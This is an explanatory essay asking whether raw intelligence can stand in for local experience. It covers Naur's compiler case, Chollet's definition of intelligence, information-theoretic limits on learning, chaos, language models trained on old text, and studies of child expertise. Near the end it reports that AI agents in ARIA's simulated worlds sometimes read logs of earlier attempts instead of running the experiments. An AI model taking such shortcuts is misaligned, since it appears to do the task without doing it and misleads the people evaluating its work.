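# Can raw intelligence substitute for local experience in unfamiliar environments?

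## What does it mean for intelligence to substitute for experience?

Intelligence substitutes for experience to the extent that a capable newcomer can do as well in a setting as a less capable person who has already spent time there. A typical example compares an excellent software engineer, on the first day with an unfamiliar program, to an ordinary engineer who has maintained it for five years. The question comes up in hiring, the psychology of expertise and the history of exploration. More recently, it has come up in artificial intelligence (AI), since systems that do very well on mathematics problems also have to work in unfamiliar offices, programs and games.

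*Programming as Theory Building* (Naur, 1985) describes a similar real case. Group A had written a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into instructions a computer can run. Group B needed a compiler for a slightly larger language on a different computer and started from group A's. They had the annotated program text, extensive written design discussion and a contract for personal advice from group A. In several major cases, group B proposed additions that didn't use facilities the compiler already had, even though its documentation discussed them at length. Members of group A instantly saw that these additions would wreck the design and suggested simple alternatives within the existing structure. Group B eventually got its compiler, but other programmers later took it over without group A's advice. After about ten years of their changes, the original structure was still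 visible but no longer useful.

Naur concluded that programmers cannot write down the most important part of what they know about a program, and that a new team cannot recover it from documents alone. That conclusion is stronger than the case supports. Nobody measured either group's ability (Naur calls group B "highly motivated", which doesn't mean they were brilliant), and perhaps a better group B would have understood what the documentation meant. Still, group B had all the documents and lacked something that group A used without effort.

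### General ability and local experience

General ability is the capacity to reason and learn across many kinds of task. Psychologists measure it with intelligence tests. In 1943 the psychologist Raymond Cattell proposed that it has two components. Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve unfamiliar, abstract problems by working out how their parts relate to each other. Crystallised intelligence is knowledge that a person has gained through experience and applies to familiar problems.

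Cattell's student John Horn illustrated the difference with a puzzle. A hospital has 100 patients. An even number of them have one leg and are wearing a shoe. Half of the rest are barefoot. How many shoes are the patients wearing? Someone who knows algebra can write $x$ for the number of one-legged patients and add up $x + \frac{1}{2}(100 - x) \times 2$, which comes to 100. A child who hasn't learned algebra might notice that half the two-legged patients wear two shoes and half wear none, so the patients average one shoe each. Both get the right answer, but the child had to work out a method instead of recalling one.

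Fluid and crystallised intelligence are hard to separate in practice. Ghisletta and Lecerf (2018), in *Crystallized and Fluid Intelligence*, note that vocabulary tests, a common measure of crystallised ability, also reflect a person's schooling, interests and profession, while most tests of fluid ability have time limits and so partly measure speed. Some critics think fluid intelligence is barely distinguishable from the single general factor common to all intelligence tests. On Cattell's "investment" theory, the two are also causally linked, because children use fluid ability to build up crystallised knowledge. If that's right, much of what an experienced person knows came from earlier reasoning, so comparing intelligence with experience partly means comparing present reasoning with past reasoning.

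Crystallised intelligence is also broader than local experience. An engineer may know a lot about compilers in general but nothing about the one they have to work on. That general knowledge is prior knowledge, meaning everything a person or machine already knows on arrival. Local experience comes from acting in one particular environment and has three parts: facts, practised skill and standing.

The facts are about how the place works, such as which part of the program breaks when someone touches it, or which customer depends on an odd feature. Some of these facts are conventions, ways of doing things that hold only because others there follow them. *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by the evaluation organisation METR, gives an example (a "PR", or pull request, is a proposed change to a program). METR asked maintainers, the people who decide which changes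 enter a public software project, to review AI-written fixes that had passed the automated tests of SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real fault reports. The maintainers would have rejected many of them, so a fix can work, in the sense the tests capture, and still fall short of what the people running the project want. The tests rarely rejected valid fixes. In a check covering 27 fault reports, maintainers found only one where this had happened.

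Practised skill is harder to pass on than facts. Naur's other case is a factory-monitoring system of about 200,000 lines of code. The producer's fault-finders had worked on it full time for several years. They diagnosed problems almost entirely from what they already knew and the annotated program text, and couldn't think of any further documentation that would help them. Programmers at the customers' sites had documentation and full guidance from the producer, but they regularly got stuck on problems that the fault-finders solved easily.

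A person has standing in a place when the people there answer their questions, grant them access, and give them the benefit of the doubt when a change looks strange. Standing depends on other people's memories of the person's past conduct. A shrewd newcomer may earn it faster than a clumsy one, but nobody can arrive with it, although a reputation from elsewhere helps if people have heard of it.

### First attempt, speed of learning and final level

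Whether intelligence can substitute for experience could mean who does better at the first attempt, who learns faster, or who ends up better, and the answers can differ for the same two people. An engineer who has maintained a system for five years will probably fix a fault sooner than an excellent engineer who has just arrived. Over the next month, the newcomer may improve much more quickly. After a few years, the newcomer may be the better engineer, or may only have caught up because the job leaves little room for further improvement. Two people can therefore both be right if one says a genius would flounder on the first day and the other says the genius would soon be running the place.

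Computer scientists already separate these quantities when they study transfer, in which a learner applies what it learned in one setting to another. Much of this work is in reinforcement learning, where a machine learns by trial and reward. *Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) lists "jumpstart" (performance at the start), "time to threshold" (how long a learner takes to reach a set level), and "asymptotic performance" (the level it finally reaches). Researchers devised these measures to judge the benefit of earlier training, but the measures work equally well for comparing a more able learner with a less able one.

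*Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) notes that researchers can measure the time a learner takes in computing time, clock time, attempts at the task or single actions. A learner who thinks for an hour and then acts once has used an hour of clock time but only one action. For judging whether intelligence substitutes for experience, the number of actions or attempts is usually the relevant measure, because learners gain local experience through attempts.

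That suggests treating substitution as a rate of exchange. Write $N(g, \theta)$ for the number of local trials that a learner with general ability $g$ needs to reach a level of performance $\theta$. Raising ability from $g$ to $g'$ then saves

$$N(g, \theta) - N(g', \theta)$$

trials. If the difference is zero, extra ability buys nothing in that environment. If $N(g', \theta)$ itself is zero, the more able learner needs no local experience at all. Most cases should fall somewhere between.

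Suppose a building has 16 unlabelled circuit breakers and exactly one of them feeds the kitchen lamp. A newcomer who switches them off one at a time will need about eight tries on average. A newcomer who switches off eight at once, checks the lamp, and keeps halving the remaining group needs four, which saves about four tries. A newcomer can't do better than that on average, because each check has only two outcomes and it takes four checks to tell 16 possibilities apart. The electrician who wired the building needs no tries because they already know which breaker it is. If the tenants will only tolerate one breaker being off at a time, the halving method is unavailable and both newcomers need about eight tries.

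So the rate of exchange depends on the environment as much as on the learner. It also changes with the level $\theta$. For example, changing a program safely may take much more local knowledge than getting it to run. The value of saving a trial varies too. Four extra flips of a breaker take a minute, but four extra attempts at a surgical operation could seriously harm a patient.

### Chollet's definition

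*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence in terms of this kind of efficiency. A system's intelligence is "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking account of prior knowledge, experience and how far the tasks differ from what the system has practised. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get a similar amount of practice on tasks that neither knew in advance, the one that ends up with more skill is more intelligent.

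Controlling for prior knowledge and experience matters because developers can use either to increase a system's skill without increasing its intelligence. A programmer can write in the answers by hand, or a system can store a huge table of situations with a good response to each and look up the nearest match. Given unlimited practice data, such a table could master any video game while having almost no capacity to deal with anything new. Chollet gives the real example of OpenAI Five, which beat top human players at the video game Dota 2 after training on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, players who weren't champions found ways to beat it reliably.

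Chollet makes the terms precise with algorithmic information theory, in which $H(s)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces $s$. Let $Sol$ be the shortest program that does a task well enough, and $IS_0$ the system before it has practised. Prior knowledge about the task is then

$$P = \frac{H(Sol) - H(Sol \mid IS_0)}{H(Sol)}$$

where $H(Sol \mid IS_0)$ is the length still needed when the starting system is available to draw on. If the solution takes 1,000 bits to write from scratch and 400 given the system, $P$ is 0.6. Experience works the same way, one step at a time: it is the amount by which each new observation shortens what remains. An uninformative observation adds nothing, however often it recurs. This is a useful correction to the everyday habit of counting experience in years, since five years of the same week may hold very little of it. The third quantity, generalisation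 difficulty, is the share of the solution still missing for someone who has only the simplest behaviour that worked in practice. It is zero when practice already covered everything.

No program can calculate $H$ in general, so real tests have to measure something else in its place. ARC-AGI-3, a set of games with unstated rules, is based on Chollet's definition and counts the actions a player takes. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) expresses the definition as a conversion ratio between information from the environment and behaviour, and counts only a player's first run at a game.

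Not everyone accepts that intelligence is efficient learning. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, grants that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the whole concept reduces to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the practical worry that tests of this kind may end up measuring aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle. Chollet claims only that his definition is useful, not that it is the one true definition. Its main limitation here is that it addresses who learns faster and leaves the other two versions of the question open. On the first day, the maintainer does better because of five years of experience, which Chollet's measure deliberately discounts.

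### Language models as newcomers

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. Developers first train it to predict the next piece of text in a very large and varied body of data, including web pages, books and program code. This stage, called pretraining, is the largest. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions and reason through problems at length. After that, the values normally stay fixed while people use the model.

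A model's context consists of the instructions, documents and record of events so far that come with a request. When a model works in a new place, its parameter values hold its prior knowledge, and its context holds most of its local experience. That experience is lost when the session ends unless other software has saved it.

An agent is a language model that acts in an environment through tools or commands and sees the results. The harness is the software around the model that feeds it observations, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. The harness can greatly affect the agent's score. The ARC Prize Foundation reports in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the model Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on a version of one game without a harness and 97.1% with one that researchers had built by hand. On another game, it scored 0.0% both with and without the harness. A harness can include its builders'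 knowledge of one kind of game, in which case the score partly reflects what they know.

*Knowledge, Reasoning, and Superintelligence* (Cotton-Barratt, 2025) applies Cattell's distinction between crystallised and fluid intelligence to machines. It treats what a model can do with very little thinking as crystallised, and the improvement the model gets from thinking at length as fluid. As a pure case of raw intelligence, it imagines a system with an IQ of perhaps 300 that knows no more about the world than people did in the year 600. Today's language models are nowhere near that. The training that gives them their ability to reason also gives them a large share of what people have written down, and they use that knowledge when they think at length.

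This makes it hard to know when a model is a newcomer. A public codebase may already be familiar to it. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that every leading model the company tested could, for some tasks, reproduce either the original human fix or details of the problem word for word. Models that had seen a problem in training were also more likely to solve it, which makes them at least as similar to the codebase's maintainer as to a new engineer.

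Keeping the test questions secret isn't enough either. Chollet's earlier puzzles show coloured grids, which the test software encodes as numbers. While checking Google's Gemini 3, the ARC Prize Foundation noticed that the model's written reasoning used the correct colour for each number, although the prompt had mentioned neither the colours nor the name of the test. The Foundation infers that the training data contained a lot of this material. A developer can also generate millions of similar puzzles and train a model on them, so a secret puzzle of the same type is hardly new to it. To measure reasoning in unfamiliar territory, a test has to use material that differs in kind from what was publicly available.

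People bring some knowledge even to an unfamiliar environment. Chollet argues that they learn efficiently because they are born with assumptions: that objects persist, that some things pursue goals, and that small numbers and simple shapes behave in certain ways. A fair test would let both people and machines use these assumptions and require no other prior knowledge. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that a machine's excellent performance on an IQ test, which was made for people, does not justify assuming that it has broad capacities outside that kind of task.

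*ARC-AGI-3* makes the stronger claim that language models' reasoning depends on how well their training covers a domain, while human reasoning is not bound by domain knowledge. The claim about people looks doubtful, because Group B seems to have reasoned considerably worse about the compiler as a result of not knowing it.

Whether pretraining should count as experience depends on the purpose of the comparison. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* describes both options: researchers can leave out earlier training and measure only from when the learner enters the new environment, or they can include it in the total. An employer choosing between a model and a maintainer should leave it out, because someone else has already paid for the pretraining. A researcher asking how efficiently the model learns has to include it, and then has to decide how much of a human engineer's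 twenty years of schooling and ordinary life to count.

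## What can no amount of reasoning work out without data?

Some questions take a minimum number of observations to answer, however well the learner reasons. This minimum is a floor on $N(g, \theta)$, the number of local trials in the rate of exchange described above. Raising general ability $g$ brings the number of trials down towards the floor but not below it. Mathematicians can calculate the floor for simple cases, and it depends mostly on what each trial reveals.

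### Locks, questions and coins

A bicycle lock with four dials of ten digits has 10,000 settings. If the owner picked one at random and the lock gives no clue except whether it opens, each failed attempt rules out exactly one setting. Anyone who avoids repeats needs about 5,000 attempts on average and 10,000 at worst, regardless of intelligence.

Now suppose the lock is worn, and each dial gives slightly when it reaches the right digit. Each dial then needs at most ten trials, so 40 trials are enough to open the four-dial lock. Ability matters a lot here, because someone has to notice the give and realise that the dials can be solved one at a time.

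A thief might also guess that the owner used a birth year. Trying every year from 1940 to 2010 takes at most 71 attempts. But that shortcut depends on knowing how people choose numbers, which the thief or somebody else once had to learn from people.

As with the circuit breakers, a yes-or-no answer can at best halve the possibilities that remain. Telling $N$ equally likely possibilities apart therefore takes at least $\log_2 N$ answers on average, or about 20 for a million possibilities and 13 for the lock's 10,000 settings. The unworn lock takes thousands of attempts because each one tests a single setting and almost always fails. The first attempt yields about 0.0015 bits, where one bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer whose two outcomes are equally likely. A good reasoner looks for tests with equally likely outcomes, but can only use tests that the environment makes possible.

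Noise raises the cost further. Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads 60% of the time. The number of flips needed to tell which is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{D(p \,\|\, q)}, \qquad D(p \,\|\, q) = p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

Here $n$ is the number of flips, $\ln$ is the natural logarithm, $\delta$ is the risk of error the learner will accept, $p$ is the coin's true chance of heads and $q$ is the chance under the rival hypothesis. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average weight of evidence one flip provides against the wrong hypothesis. With $p = 0.6$ and $q = 0.5$, $D$ is about 0.020. With $\delta = 0.05$, the numerator is about 3.0, so $n$ is about 150. If the coin lands heads 51% of the time instead, $n$ rises to about 15,000.

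The formula gives only a rough number of flips, and the exact number depends partly on the method. Someone who fixes the number beforehand needs about 270 flips to keep the risk of error at 5% either way. Someone who keeps a running tally and stops once the evidence is strong enough needs about 130 on average. Abraham Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no procedure with the same error rates needs fewer on average. So a clever experimenter can roughly halve the average number of flips here, but can't reduce it further without accepting more errors.

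### The price of trying things out

Most local experience comes from acting, and bad actions cause losses. Mathematicians study this with bandit problems, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown chances of paying out. Each pull of a worse machine lowers the gambler's expected winnings, but the gambler can't know which machines are worse without trying them.

In 1985 Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved a lower bound on this loss. It applies to any strategy that does well in the long run whatever the machines' true payout rates are. Over a large number of pulls $T$, such a strategy must on average pull an inferior machine at least about

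$$\frac{\ln T}{D(p_i \,\|\, p^*)}$$

times, where $p_i$ is the inferior machine's chance of paying out and $p^*$ is the best machine's. If the chances are 50% and 60%, this comes to roughly 450 of the first 10,000 pulls. Each costs a tenth of a payout, so the gambler loses about 45 payouts out of 6,000.

The gambler can't safely give up on a machine sooner, because a good machine sometimes has a bad run. A strategy that abandoned machines faster would do better on this pair but much worse on some other. A regular who already knows which machine is better loses nothing, and a newcomer can match that only with luck or prior knowledge.

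How much this matters depends on the stakes. Inexperience reduced the winnings by less than 1%, which is a small loss. But if the machines were two drugs, 450 patients would have received the worse one.

### Why simple environments are cheap to learn

The lock and the coin come with a known list of possibilities. A newcomer usually has no such list, and without assumptions about what is likely, data alone won't help. Suppose a lamp was on for the last three days. There are 16 possible on-off histories for those three days and tomorrow. Two fit what was observed, one with the lamp on tomorrow and one with it off. Someone who treats all 16 as equally likely has therefore learned nothing about tomorrow.

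David Wolpert proved in 1996 that all learning methods do equally well on cases they haven't seen, when averaged over every possible problem with equal weight. He and William Macready extended this result to search in 1997. These results are known as the no-free-lunch theorems.

The theorems don't rule out general intelligence, because almost all the problems they average over are patternless, like the randomly set lock, whereas lamps tend to be on timers or near people with habits. They do establish that a learner has to favour some possibilities before the data come in, and will do well only where those preferences suit the environment. Chollet thinks people are born with assumptions about objects and goals, which are preferences of this kind.

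Ray Solomonoff worked out an idealised set of preferences in the 1960s. His ideal predictor considers every hypothesis that a computer program can express, and gives more weight to shorter programs, halving the weight for each extra bit of length. It then updates the weights as observations come in. Solomonoff later proved that if the shortest program describing the environment is $K$ bits long, then

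$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} E\left[(m_t - \mu_t)^2\right] \le \frac{\ln 2}{2} K$$

where $m_t$ is the predictor's probability that the next bit of data is a 1, $\mu_t$ is the true probability, and $E$ is the average over the ways the data might turn out. For a 1,000-bit environment, the total squared error never exceeds about 347, even over an endless stream of data. If the environment contains no randomness, the predictor guesses wrong at most about 1,000 times, ever.

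An ideal learner therefore makes few mistakes while learning an environment with a short description, but it may make many if the description is long. A directory of 10,000 random seven-digit telephone numbers contains about 230,000 bits, and even an ideal learner would have to see nearly all of it. The bound also allows mistakes at any time, including when a mistake would be fatal.

Solomonoff's method describes what could be learned from the data, but no computer can run it because it requires checking infinitely many programs. Real learners may learn much less. *Can AI Achieve "Einstein-Style" Scientific Breakthroughs?* (Zhang, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, describes a case in which the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues gave an AI model data from many simulated planetary systems, all obeying Newton's law of gravity. The model did learn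 something, but it produced a different law of gravity for each system, and every one was wrong. The law was short and the examples were plentiful, so the failure was due to the model's limitations.

### Physics from a falling apple

*That Alien Message* (2008), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, is a short story about how large this shortfall might be in people. It is set in a world where the average IQ is 140. One day the stars begin to flicker, sending one bit per second. After a month and a half, people have received a grid of about four million bits, and another arrives every ten years.

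The world's scientists spend the time between grids thinking. From the first grid, they guess that it is a picture of objects in five-dimensional space. The second lets them work out equations of motion. The third forces them to make a major correction, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they expected.

Yudkowsky argues through a story that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching through a webcam "would invent General Relativity as a hypothesis" by the third frame of a falling apple, although it might still rank Newton's theory higher. (General relativity is Einstein's theory of gravity, in which matter curves space and time.) He accepts that one more bit can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, but argues that this limit is far above anything people have achieved.

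Bit counts alone favour Yudkowsky's argument. An uncompressed frame from a cheap webcam contains about seven million bits, and the equations of general relativity would probably fit in a few thousand. But the bits help only if they bear on the question. *That Alien Message* acknowledges this, noting that a bit with no correlation to some quantity carries no information about it.

titotal, the pen name of a computational physicist, replied on the web forum LessWrong in 2023 that three frames contain almost nothing that bears on the question. They might reveal that objects exist in three dimensions and that the apple accelerates. After that the returns diminish quickly, because frame 21 shows little that the first 20 didn't.

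In Newton's theory, every mass attracts every other, but two apples falling side by side don't visibly approach each other. titotal calculates that the gravitational force between two 100-gram apples half a metre apart is about two trillionths of a newton, while a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, billions of times more. Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball and a delicate balance inside a cage that kept out the wind to measure the attraction between objects.

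Many other theories fit the frames. The ground might pull on everything equally, or the camera might be aboard an accelerating spaceship. Newton's explanation requires an object with about $10^{25}$ times the apple's mass, which is out of shot. titotal also reveals that the apple and grass pictures in the post are computer graphics, made by software that contains neither theory of gravity.

Einstein's route to general relativity began with a thought similar to the spaceship explanation, that someone in a closed lift can't tell gravity from acceleration. A very good reasoner might well reach the same idea from a falling apple, but would have difficulty finding out whether it is true.

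The coin formula shows roughly how hard it is to tell the two theories apart from video. Suppose they disagree by a billionth of a metre about where the apple will be, roughly the size of relativity's correction over a one-metre drop, and the webcam is accurate to a millimetre. For measurements with ordinary bell-curve noise, $D$ is half the square of the ratio of the disagreement to the noise, or about $5 \times 10^{-13}$. Telling the theories apart would take about six trillion frames, more than 6,000 years of video at 30 frames per second. With a camera accurate to a thousandth of a millimetre, it would take a little over two days. These figures are optimistic, because they assume the viewer knows everything else about the scene exactly, including the air and the strength of gravity at that spot. Unlike a better camera, better reasoning about the same frames would help very little.

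A weaker version of Yudkowsky's claim is still defensible. The frames don't favour Newton over Einstein either, so the ranking depends on which theory is simpler, and a reasoner fluent in curved geometry might find the two about equally simple. General relativity could then be among the candidates from the start. titotal considers this version and objects that a monkey at a typewriter could also produce the right equation, and that what matters is whether the knowledge is useful. I think this undervalues a good list of candidates, which the reasoner can use to decide what to observe next. Here that would be Mercury, whose orbit shifts by about a hundredth of a degree per century more than Newton's theory predicts, though the reasoner would still have to observe the shift.

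### Laws and accidents

General relativity is a favourable example for raw intelligence, because it's short and holds everywhere. Facts about a particular place are often neither.

Some facts need no observation. A reasoner in a sealed room could find the millionth prime number, or the best move in a chess position if it knew the rules. Other facts follow from a short law once someone has identified it. With Newton's law of gravity and a few sightings of a comet, an astronomer can predict the comet's position for years to come. But someone still has to measure the strength of gravity, because the law doesn't specify it.

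Reasoning alone cannot work out facts that could have been different under the same laws of physics, such as which breaker feeds the kitchen lamp, which species reached an island first, or where a program's designers decided to handle errors. The laws describe how things change from a starting point, but finding out what the starting point was takes data. Similarly, reasoning can show that a town needs a convention for which side of the road to drive on, but not which side the town chose.

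A good reasoner can often infer one arbitrary fact from another, because such facts leave traces. For example, a newcomer at a breaker panel might notice dust on every switch except one and try that switch first. This saves trials, but it relies on finding more data in the scene, so it fails if an electrician has just wiped the panel.

The later events of *That Alien Message* fit this division better than the story's moral does. Before the scientists gain power over the aliens who sent the grids, they study the aliens' psychology by talking with them, get onto their internet and read their physics papers. They needed the aliens' own records for much of what they did.

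### The limit set by chaos

Some facts remain out of reach even for someone who knows both the law and the starting point very well. In a chaotic system, tiny differences at the start grow exponentially. Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, works through an example for the research group AI Impacts. A ball bounces without friction between three round disks, each with radius $R$ and at least a distance $L$ from the others. If the ball's path is off by a small amount $db$ before a bounce, the curved surface turns that into an error in direction, and by the next disk the path is off by at least

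$$\frac{2L}{R}\, db$$

With $R$ = 2 cm and $L$ = 5 cm, the error grows at least fivefold per bounce. An initial error the width of an atom grows to at least 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so nobody can predict whether the ball will hit the next one. Quantum mechanics rules out a much smaller initial error.

Measuring the starting position a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about four bounces. A player who can aim to within a tenth of a millimetre can predict about three bounces, so perfect engineering and unlimited intelligence together would add fewer than ten more.

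Chaos limits experienced players just as much, so someone who has played the same pinball machine for twenty years can't predict the thirteenth bounce either. Heninger points out that professionals score by avoiding the disks, catching the ball on a flipper and sending it up a ramp that reliably brings it back. A newcomer could learn which ramps are reliable by playing briefly or watching someone else.

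*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, a reply to arguments of this kind, objects that they would also rule out successful human planning. People live among chaotic systems too, and they still make plans that work. To show that chaos will hold back a far more capable reasoner, someone would have to establish that people have already found nearly all the predictable structure in the world. The reply adds that it's sometimes possible to control a system that nobody can predict. For instance, rapid vibration can hold a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from another, a standard example of chaos) upright.

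AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argues that a superintelligence might find patterns in chaotic systems that people have missed, but could not recover the information that chaos has made unpredictable. Controlling such a system usually takes either physical access or fresh observations. A pinball player who could nudge the ball after every bounce would only need to predict one bounce ahead, but they would have to be at the machine, watching.

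### Training a model on the world of 1911

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed an experiment to test how far an AI system can reason from a fixed set of data. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (February 2026), he would train the system only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He would consider a system that succeeded to be artificial general intelligence.

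This is a much fairer test than the apple. By 1911, astronomers had known about Mercury's odd orbit for half a century, Einstein had published special relativity, and Riemann's geometry of curved spaces was decades old. Einstein's success shows that what was known by then, plus a few more years of work, was enough for at least one person.

In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that Einstein had too few observations to generalise from, so he must have reached his new axioms by a third kind of reasoning, abduction, which means inventing an explanation. On this view, a language model could plausibly derive the consequences of Einstein's axioms but is "structurally incapable" of the leap to them. I doubt that scarce data is enough to show that Einstein needed a different kind of reasoning. Solomonoff's ideal predictor also needs little data when the law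 is short, mainly because it prefers simple hypotheses. Experiments are needed to test whether language models have a good enough version of that preference.

Early experiments have had poor results. Zhang reports that Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model on text from before 1900. Hla then described to it the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and Einstein's thought experiment about the lift. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta, but it mostly imitated the language of old physics texts without connecting the phenomena.

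This shows little, because the historical models are weak. TypewriterLM, the model in *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), does about as well as GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, on a test of school science questions. A model that can barely answer those won't derive general relativity, whatever texts it has. The weakness is partly a result of the test itself, because a language model gets much of its general ability from its training text. Cutting that text off at 1911 therefore also limits the ability that Hassabis wants to test.

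Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, tried an easier version. They trained a model on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of pre-1931 English text, then showed it a few example programs in Python, a programming language from the 1990s, and asked it to write new ones. It managed only one-line programs and small changes to the examples. Its best result was turning a function that encodes a message into one that decodes it, by changing a plus sign to a minus. The results improve slowly with scale, and the team thinks there is enough old text to train a model about as good as the original ChatGPT.

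Keeping later information out of the training data is also difficult. Levine and colleagues found that their model had learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such facts can get in through modern documents with wrong dates or old documents with later editors' notes. They also used a current Claude model to judge their model's answers while training it to converse, which could also have introduced modern habits. If a much stronger 1911 model did produce Einstein's equations, researchers would first need to check whether the equations were in its training data.

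ARIA (2026), a British government research agency, avoids this problem by putting AI agents in simulated worlds with invented physical laws, which the agents have to discover by experiment. In early runs, some agents could see the logs of previous attempts and sometimes tried to read those instead of doing the experiments.

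## Do able novices match less able people who know the domain?

Able novices usually don't match less able people who know the domain when the task is to understand or remember something from it. The gap is smaller at work, where able newcomers sometimes outperform less able people who have been in the job for years. Much depends on whether "knowing the domain" means having learned a lot about it or only having spent a long time in it.

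### Stored patterns

The classic evidence on how experts differ from novices comes from chess. In the 1940s the psychologist Adriaan de Groot showed players a position from a real game for a few seconds, then asked them to rebuild it from memory. Masters placed nearly every piece correctly, while weaker players placed far fewer. He also had players think aloud while choosing a move. The grandmasters didn't look much further ahead than good club players, but they considered better moves.

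In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon added a control. They showed positions to a master, a good club player and a beginner for five seconds each. When the positions came from the middle of real games, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly on the first try, the club player about eight and the beginner about four. When the pieces stood on random squares, all three players placed only a few, so the master didn't simply have a better memory. Chase and Simon concluded that the master had stored thousands of familiar groups of pieces, such as a castled king behind its pawns. The master remembered a handful of groups, while the beginner remembered a handful of single pieces. (Later experiments found that strong players keep a small advantage on random boards, probably because a few familiar groups turn up by chance.)

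The patterns help with more than memory, because players also learn what tends to follow from each one. A master who recognises a weak pawn structure already knows some ways to attack it and doesn't have to work them out.

Chess is a special case, though, because a player with unlimited time could work out all of this from the rules. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion partly by examining up to 200 million positions a second. A fast enough reasoner can therefore do without a master's patterns, but it would still need the electrician's knowledge of the breaker panel.

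In 1978 Michelene Chi compared children who played chess well with adults who didn't. The children remembered chess positions better, although the adults were better at remembering strings of digits. So the adults' better general memory didn't make up for the chess patterns they didn't know. But Chi compared children with adults, not people of higher and lower intelligence. To compare an able novice with a less able expert, researchers have to measure both ability and knowledge in the same people.

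### Soccer stories and baseball stories

Schneider, Körkel and Weinert (1989), in *Domain-Specific Knowledge and Memory Performance*, tested this with 576 German schoolchildren. Each child took a verbal ability test and answered 13 questions about soccer, and those who got at least eight right counted as experts. The researchers also split the children in each grade into high-aptitude and low-aptitude halves. The children then listened twice to a story about a young player's match while reading along. About 15 minutes later, they answered ten questions about it.

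Three of these questions required an inference, because the story left out something that the reader had to fill in. The average number of correct inferences was:

| Group | Grade 3 | Grade 5 | Grade 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-aptitude experts | 1.71 | 2.25 | 2.50 |
| Low-aptitude experts | 1.85 | 2.49 | 2.59 |
| High-aptitude novices | 0.60 | 1.36 | 1.99 |
| Low-aptitude novices | 0.83 | 1.48 | 1.72 |

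Low-aptitude soccer experts did better than high-aptitude novices in every grade. Low-aptitude experts in third grade even did better than high-aptitude novices in fifth grade. Among the experts, aptitude made no significant difference.

The second experiment is more convincing than the first, which used only three questions. In the second, 185 children retold the story, and the researchers counted how many of its 36 ideas each child included. In grade 5, low-aptitude experts recalled an average of 17.5 ideas, while high-aptitude novices recalled 10.9. The experts were also better at picking out the important sentences and at predicting how much they would remember.

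Splitting children into halves is another weakness, because it discards information and can hide a real effect of aptitude. Schneider and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using each child's actual scores. Aptitude typically explained 1% to 3% of the variation in performance, while soccer knowledge usually explained more than 25%.

Other limits are harder to remove. Some of the inferences may have required facts that novices couldn't work out by reasoning, such as a rule they had never heard of. Aptitude did matter among the seventh-graders for finding contradictions, which didn't always require soccer knowledge. For example, the story first described the hero as fast and later as slow. The high-aptitude novices were also the upper half of ordinary school classes, not exceptionally gifted children. Finally, the task was to follow a story about a match, which is very different from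 playing in one.

The story was also deliberately easy to read. In 1981 John Bransford and colleagues had fifth-graders study a harder passage about robots, a subject probably none of them knew well. The more able children were clearly better at asking themselves useful questions and drawing on what they already knew. Schneider and colleagues suggest that general ability matters more as the task gets harder and the learner knows less about the subject. If so, ability could matter a lot in unfamiliar settings, where both conditions often hold.

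Two studies of baseball had similar results to the soccer studies. Walker (1987) gave adults a passage about baseball, and those with low aptitude who knew a lot about baseball recalled more of it than those with high aptitude who knew little. Recht and Leslie (1988) grouped seventh- and eighth-graders by reading ability and knowledge of baseball. The children read an account of a game, silently acted out what happened, retold and summarised the account, and sorted its sentences by importance. Knowledge helped on every measure, while reading ability had no detectable effect. Acting out the game is a useful check because a child can do it without being good at writing or speaking.

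### Ability among children with similar knowledge

Schneider and Bjorklund (1992), in *Expertise, Aptitude, and Strategic Remembering*, expected to find the same result with a different task but did not. They gave 225 second- and fourth-graders 20 soccer-related pictures, such as a corner kick and a goal net. The children had two minutes to arrange the pictures however they liked and two more to study them, then wrote down as many as they could remember.

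In grade 4, high-IQ experts recalled 76% of the soccer pictures and low-IQ experts 63%. High-IQ novices recalled 62% and low-IQ novices 51%. Knowledge and IQ made about the same difference to recall, so high-IQ novices roughly matched low-IQ experts. In grade 2, high-IQ novices did slightly better than low-IQ experts, recalling 44% against 41%.

Even among the children who knew the most about soccer, those with high IQs remembered more soccer pictures than those with low IQs. Schneider and Bjorklund compared only the top and bottom quarters on the soccer quiz, to check whether the experts had known too little for their knowledge to replace ability. In the top quarter, high-IQ children recalled 73% of the soccer pictures and low-IQ children 58%. On a list of everyday objects, the same two groups recalled 56% and 53%. If knowledge made ability redundant, IQ should have made less difference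 on the soccer pictures, but it made more. This comparison included only 48 experts.

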